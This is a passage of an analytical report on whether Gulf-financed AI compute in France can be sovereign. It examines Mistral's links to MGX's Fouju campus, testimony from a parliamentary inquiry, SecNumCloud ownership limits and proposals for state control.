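Mistral has not named MGX or any other Gulf fund as an investor. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists ASML, DST Global, Andreessen Horowitz, Bpifrance, General Catalyst, Index Ventures, Lightspeed and Nvidia for the September 2025 round. For the 2026 round, Verdict lists others, including Advent, funds managed by BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

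MGX may have come close to investing in Mistral. Before the 2025 round, InforCapital reported that Mistral was seeking $1 billion from MGX and venture capital firms at a $10 billion valuation. Mistral then raised more than that, at a higher valuation, but MGX was not among the listed investors.

These lists cover participants in funding rounds, not all of Mistral's shareholders. A Gulf fund could have bought shares from an earlier investor or invested in one of the venture funds that own Mistral shares. There is no evidence of a direct stake in Mistral, though, and Mistral's known connection to MGX is its own 1% stake in Campus IA, which MGX controls.

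### The links to Fouju

| Link | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in Campus IA | Mistral holds 1% | Contractual |
| Common shareholders | Bpifrance and Nvidia own shares in both Mistral and Campus IA | Contractual, but with no known effect on capacity |
| Nvidia chips | Mistral has bought them; the partners plan to have them at Fouju | Contractual for Mistral, announced for the campus |
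| Mistral Compute at Fouju | No data centre built yet | Planned for 2028 at the earliest |
| Mistral's access to capacity | Partners' statement of June 2026 | Announced, with no published terms |

The shareholding is the firmest of these links but probably the least useful to Mistral. A 1% stake would not normally entitle a company to space in a data centre, and any special rights would be in the confidential shareholders' agreement. Nvidia's role as a common supplier is even less significant, because Nvidia supplies nearly every large AI data centre in Europe.

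The more important link is the partners' promise of access, made on 1 June 2026 at the Choose France summit. According to their statement, as carried by Gulf Today, Campus IA will support Mistral by "providing access to compute capacity at scale across sites". They did not specify the number of megawatts, price, start date or duration. The statement does not use the word "priority", although the arrangement is sometimes described as priority access. Mistral's priority tier is an unrelated service for API customers. The French government's entry on the campus in the Choose France press kit lists Mistral as a partner in the joint venture but does not mention access.

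The partners also called Mistral the project's "anchor French AI champion". They may have meant that Mistral would be an anchor tenant, a large customer whose lease helps a property developer to borrow, but neither Mistral nor Campus IA has published a lease.

It is unclear whom Mistral would sign with. Its landlord would normally be a developer that had taken a plot, such as Khazna, rather than Campus IA itself. Campus IA could make access for Mistral a condition when it sells a plot, or use its stake in the developer's project to press for it. Otherwise, other companies will control the access that Campus IA is promising.

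"Compute capacity" is also ambiguous. Mistral might rent powered space and install its own GPUs, as at Bruyères, which would make Fouju another site for Mistral Compute. Or it might rent GPUs that another company has installed, as it has from CoreWeave, which would make it a customer of someone else's cloud, though it could resell what it rented. Either way, some of the rent would probably pass through the developer to Campus IA and then to MGX, so MGX could earn money from Mistral Compute without owning a share in Mistral.

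### What access could change

Bruyères, at 44 MW, is 4.4% of the size planned for Fouju. With the same mix of chips, Fouju's 1 GW would hold about 400,000 GPUs, compared with 18,000 at Bruyères. Mistral's share of Fouju would presumably be much smaller than the full 1 GW, though the partners did not specify it in their statement. If Mistral took 200 MW, as much as its 2027 target for all of Europe, it would have room for about 80,000 GPUs, four and a half times what it has at Bruyères. It could fit somewhat fewer GPUs of a newer generation that draws more power per chip.

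Mistral cannot use the Fouju campus to meet its 2027 target, because the first data centres there are due to open in early 2028. The grid connection could delay it further, since running 200 MW of computers would take about 280 MW from the grid, based on the ratio for the whole campus. RTE has promised less than that for all the buildings in the first stage of the connection, so Mistral could not run that many computers there before the second stage, due by the end of 2029.

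Mistral would also have to buy or rent the chips. At the price implied by the March loan, 80,000 GPUs would cost about $4.8 billion, or more than €4 billion, which is more than Mistral raised in September 2026. It would probably need to borrow most of the money. The Microsoft deal and the advance sales could help, since lenders could see who would pay for the machines.

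## Whether compute financed from the Gulf can be sovereign

Thibaud Desfossés, the MGX executive who runs Campus IA, has promised that the Fouju site "will be an essential pillar of France's digital and technological sovereignty", as Petitjean reports. Cyrielle Chatelain, the Ecologist deputy who wrote the parliamentary inquiry's report of July 2026, seriously doubts that it will strengthen French sovereignty. They disagree partly about what sovereignty means.

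### Five meanings of "sovereign"

People who call a data centre sovereign may be making any of these claims:

- Location: the machines are in France, where French courts and inspectors can physically reach them.
- Control: French or European owners decide what happens to the company and its assets.
- Law: only European law can force anyone to hand over the data.
- Supply: no foreign government or company can cut off chips, spare parts or software updates.
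- Use: European companies, researchers and public bodies get the capacity, on terms they can afford.

| Meaning | Fouju campus | Mistral Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes, once it has machines | Mostly: France now, Sweden next, with an American option for API customers |
| Control | No: MGX holds 70% | Probably: a French company, but with many foreign investors |
| Law | Depends on each tenant | Largely, except for capacity that Microsoft uses |
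| Supply | No | No |
| Use | No known guarantee beyond Mistral's share | Partly: European customers, but also Microsoft |

Legally, sovereignty depends on who runs the computers. Under the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities can order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over data it holds abroad. At the Assemblée nationale hearing of 21 April 2026, Bpifrance's Arnaud Caudoux said that the bank makes its American cloud suppliers keep its data in France, with backups in Europe, and that it encrypts the data and holds the keys. Philippe Latombe, the deputy who chaired the inquiry, replied that storing data in France does not shield it from American law, and that computers have to decrypt data to process it. Caudoux said that the bank brings sensitive calculations back to its own machines. Few AI customers could do the same, because they rent GPUs for processing that their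 own machines cannot handle.

An American cloud company at Fouju would therefore be within reach of American law, and so would Microsoft when it uses Mistral's GPUs. Chatelain told the inquiry that the US government had sent Microsoft more than 5,500 requests for data in the second half of 2025 and Google more than 60,000, and that Google had complied with 89% of those it received. Many of these requests probably concern ordinary criminal cases. The figures show that the US government uses this power routinely, but give little indication of how often it affects French companies.

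Neither project has a sovereign supply of chips. Bpifrance's Thierry Sommelet said that anyone who wants to do AI today has to buy from Nvidia or possibly AMD, since Google and Amazon keep their designs to themselves. He added that the partners were discussing alternatives, but those chips would be American too. Latombe asked why the bank did not persuade the Emiratis to back European chip designers. Caudoux answered that taking on Nvidia was very risky, though Bpifrance does manage a fund with a stake in SiPearl, a European chip designer.

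The risk of a cut-off became more concrete on 12 June 2026, when the American government required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chatelain, Latombe told colleagues that the "kill switch" was now a reality. A chip embargo would take effect more slowly than the suspension of a model, which a company can switch off on its own servers in minutes. GPUs already in France would keep working after their maker stopped deliveries, but computing capacity would suffer over months and years as parts failed and no newer chips arrived.

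### Bpifrance's case for the campus

At the April hearing, Caudoux said the French state could not have financed the whole campus. Bpifrance invests about €5 billion a year in company shares across the economy, so a campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion would use up six to ten years of that budget. Latombe asked whether the bank had approached European investors, such as the software company SAP or the German retail group Schwarz, which has its own cloud business. Sommelet replied that there had been no active search for other investors, only for customers.

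But most of that money is for buildings and chips, which Campus IA does not have to buy. France could plausibly have afforded a majority stake in the land company and left foreign developers to finance the rest. The cost of the campus explains why France needed outside money, but not why MGX needed 70% of the company that chooses the developers.

Caudoux also compared the campus to an airport or a motorway with a foreign investor, which stays in the country and serves its residents. Latombe had objected that France was giving away its one remaining advantage, cheap and stable nuclear power, to competitors of its own companies. He said the Emiratis had gas and the Americans had shale gas. Caudoux replied that it was at least better for the climate to run these computers on nuclear power.

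The comparison with motorways is weaker than it sounds. Any driver can use a French toll motorway, and the state has a say in the tolls and gets the road back when the concession ends. The owner of a data centre, by contrast, can let the whole building to one customer at whatever price they agree. Nobody has announced rules for Fouju that would prevent this.

Chatelain objected that France was putting public money into a site for Emirati and American data centres, which would serve American products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Bpifrance's main argument in reply was that Europeans need somewhere at home to train and run their models. Caudoux said that without such sites they would be completely dependent on computers abroad. Sharing the first sites with American customers would help to pay for them.

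The testimony on demand supports Chatelain. Requests amounted to three or four times the site's capacity, or 3 to 4 GW based on the planned 1 GW. Sommelet said that most of the demand was American, which puts the American share above 1.5 GW, so American companies could fill Fouju on their own. He said French companies were asking for megawatts, whereas some of the customers wanting several hundred megawatts would inevitably be non-European.

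Chatelain then asked what would make access easier for European companies. Sommelet said he could not promise them better conditions because nothing had yet been signed on who would move in or on what terms. Six weeks later the partners promised Mistral access but published no terms. Latombe had already argued that Mistral could not build a European industry alone while American companies were buying up the rest of the market. Caudoux thought it wrong to assume that Europe had lost.

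Strong demand could help Europeans, because Campus IA can turn away an American customer without leaving a plot empty. But a majority owner seeking the best return has little reason to prefer a smaller customer with weaker credit unless a contract requires it.

It is also unclear who will make money from the site. Chatelain cited an estimate by Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy digital services, that Europeans spend €264 billion on American software and cloud services, and asked whether the campus would reduce that spending. Caudoux said that data centre operators and their users would share the value, in proportions that nobody could yet predict. The operators' share may be modest. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the inquiry that electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of producing AI output, and that the chips, which cost far more, add almost no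 value in France.

Finally, Bpifrance argued that its minority stake would bring what Sommelet called a little sovereignty into the agreements with other companies. He said the bank had negotiated for part of the financial returns to go to research and training, perhaps as cheap computing time. Latombe asked how the partners would keep sensitive doctoral research at École Polytechnique safe from the project's shareholders. Sommelet had no precise answer. He said having the machines in France gave some physical protection but no guarantee.

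Bpifrance's stake also gives it less influence as the project moves from land to buildings. If Campus IA sold a plot and kept 20% of the developer's project, Bpifrance, which owns 25% of Campus IA, would indirectly own 5% of the building and none of the tenant's computers. The best time to impose conditions is before the sale, because afterwards the developer chooses its customers.

### MGX's ties and how they could reach Fouju

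Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the Emirati president, heads MGX and chairs G42, which co-founded it. Petitjean writes that Tahnoon was a security adviser to the Emirati state for ten years and was directly involved in Project Raven, which spied on other governments, dissidents and human rights activists. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, used to run DarkMatter, a surveillance and cybersecurity company that Petitjean links to the Emirati security services. MGX did not reply to Petitjean's questions.

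This history would matter most at Fouju if an Emirati company operated the computers. Chatelain names Khazna, which MGX part-owns, as the likely developer of the first phase. If Khazna supplies only space, power and cooling, its staff can enter the building but have no passwords for the tenants' machines. If it also rents out GPUs, customers will have to trust it with their data. Petitjean reports no case of MGX or Khazna misusing access to a French site.

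MGX's American investments could affect the campus more directly through the choice of tenants. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and took part in the purchase of TikTok's American business. It is also a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres in the United States, and in an infrastructure fund with Microsoft and BlackRock. If one of these companies rented space at Fouju, MGX could profit as both landlord and investor.

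In written answers to the inquiry, Bpifrance cited MGX's "excellent access" to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as a reason for the joint venture. That access would help fill the site, but it fits poorly with the bank's mandate to attract French and European developers. Sommelet, who stressed that he could not speak for MGX, thought it wanted a profitable investment and a wider role for Emirati companies such as Khazna as oil declines. Neither aim requires MGX to favour French users or work against them.

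The ties to Donald Trump's circle have not been shown to affect the Fouju campus. In March 2025 MGX announced a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Petitjean, the deal used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto business. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that another fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty that January. Two weeks after news of the $2 billion deal, Petitjean writes, the Trump administration lifted its predecessor's limits on advanced chip exports to the UAE, and G42 was one of the main beneficiaries. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not prove an exchange of favours.

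Those export rules covered chips going to the UAE, and the chips for Fouju would go to France. The rules would affect the campus only if Washington started to consider who owns a buyer as well as where it is located. Khazna would then be more exposed than an independent tenant such as Mistral. Such a change is plausible, since G42's dealings with Chinese companies have already drawn attention in Congress. American policy on chips can also change quickly, as the same episode shows.

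MGX could also run short of money. Chatelain asked whether the situation in Iran might affect Emirati investment. Sommelet saw no clear effect so far and thought the situation might even encourage the Emiratis to invest more abroad.

Near Grenoble, a company called DataOne is preparing a data centre for Core42, part of G42. DataOne's chief executive told the inquiry that he could suggest European users but that Core42 would decide, because it owned the GPUs. At Fouju, Mistral may end up with its own GPUs on an Emirati landlord's site. The Grenoble arrangement gives an Emirati company more power over the computing, even though Core42 does not own the building.

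### How SecNumCloud would judge the campus

SecNumCloud, the French state's security qualification for cloud services, also distinguishes between landlords and operators. Under version 3.2 of the requirements, which the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI published in 2022, no single shareholder from outside the European Union may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. Nor may these shareholders have a veto or appoint most of the board.

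Campus IA would exceed both ownership limits. MGX's 70% is almost three times the individual limit, and with Nvidia's 4% the non-European total is 74%, nearly twice the collective limit. To comply, MGX would have to sell at least 46% of the company to Europeans. Selling 46% would leave MGX with 24% and reduce the non-European total to 28%.

Campus IA does not need SecNumCloud qualification because it sells land, not cloud services. A cloud provider's administrators can often copy customers' data, so a foreign owner or court could press the provider to hand it over. A landlord can raise the rent or refuse to renew a lease, and an operator can cut the power, but neither can normally read what is on a tenant's machines. A European cloud company could therefore seek the qualification for a service at Fouju, provided its non-European suppliers had no technical means of accessing the data. The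 qualification would protect its customers' data, but it would not protect the company from a landlord that wanted it to leave.

ANSSI would judge Mistral on its own shareholders. ASML's 11% would not count towards the limits because ASML is Dutch, but the stakes of Nvidia, Samsung and the American funds would. Published investor lists do not give the size of those stakes, so outsiders cannot tell whether together they exceed 39%.

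The qualification matters for selling to the state, though that market is still small. In her own summary of the inquiry's report, Cyrielle Chatelain puts orders through the state's main public cloud contract at €84 million in 2025. Qualified providers won about half of what central government departments ordered. Orders on this scale cannot sustain a gigawatt campus. SecNumCloud also does not solve the supply problem, because it allows European companies to run American software. Caudoux considers such services secure, but Chatelain warns that the American supplier could stop updating the software.

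### The July 2026 report and the government's position

According to RTE figures in Chatelain's final report, developers from outside the European Union account for 53% of the 14.9 GW that data centre projects have reserved on the transmission network, French developers for 44% and other Europeans for 3%. Kloetzli cites the report for the claim that non-Europeans have over 90%, but this appears to be a misreading. French and other European data centre specialists have 9%, but most of the remaining French share belongs to property and energy companies.

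The developer's nationality is a poor guide to who will use the computers. More than 9 GW of the total belongs to property companies, energy companies and investment funds, which will probably rent space to the highest bidder. Chatelain expects the hyperscalers, the largest American cloud companies, to win because they can sign contracts worth tens of billions of euros. Digital Realty's French revenue offers some support for this, with 60% coming from non-European customers and 45% from hyperscalers.

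The report finds nothing binding to ensure that European companies will use the Fouju site, apart from Mistral's share and the partnership with École Polytechnique. Chatelain proposes a moratorium on data centres developed by investment funds, property companies or non-European companies, and on those not intended for European users. As worded, this would cover Fouju, although Campus IA has since obtained its first permits. The moratorium would be a very blunt way to protect French interests, because it would stop at least 11.6 GW of the 14.9 GW, including 3.3 GW that French property companies have reserved.

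Her proposals for public control are more precise. The state could authorise only projects that are immune to non-European law and open to a range of AI models. It could grant concessions, which would make data centres more like Caudoux's motorways. Or it could set up an investment company with a public majority, which could borrow more cheaply than private developers.

She proposes a golden share in Mistral, which would let the state veto some ownership changes and sales of strategic assets. This would require Parliament to change the law and Bpifrance to raise its stake from 2% to 5%. At Mistral's September 2026 valuation of about €21 billion, the extra 3% would cost around €630 million.

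The government has instead supported foreign investment. France and the UAE formalised their partnership in May 2024, and the state later assigned the Fouju site to MGX under RTE's fast-track procedure. A government task force helps 57 companies with data centre projects, 29 of them from outside the European Union. The status of "project of major national interest" makes building easier. Latombe had persuaded deputies to reserve it for European companies, but a joint committee of the two chambers removed the restriction. Chatelain concludes that the policy is meant to attract foreign investment rather than to strengthen sovereignty. Sommelet described Bpifrance's mandate as securing France's place in large AI infrastructure, which makes having the sites a goal in itself.

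Ophélie Coelho, an independent researcher on the politics of digital technology, told the inquiry that data centres create value but that little of it stays in the European countries that host them. She named BlackRock and Vanguard alongside Emirati and Chinese investors, so her criticism applies to foreign capital in general. Petitjean focuses more on MGX, because of its links to an authoritarian state and to American technology companies. The defenders quoted here, Caudoux, Sommelet and Desfossés, all work for shareholders in the project.

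Another argument for Gulf money is that Gulf investors carry much of the risk. Chatelain herself worries that investment in data centres has become a bubble. If the bubble bursts, MGX will bear most of the losses on shares in Campus IA, while the land, the grid connection and any finished buildings will still be in France.
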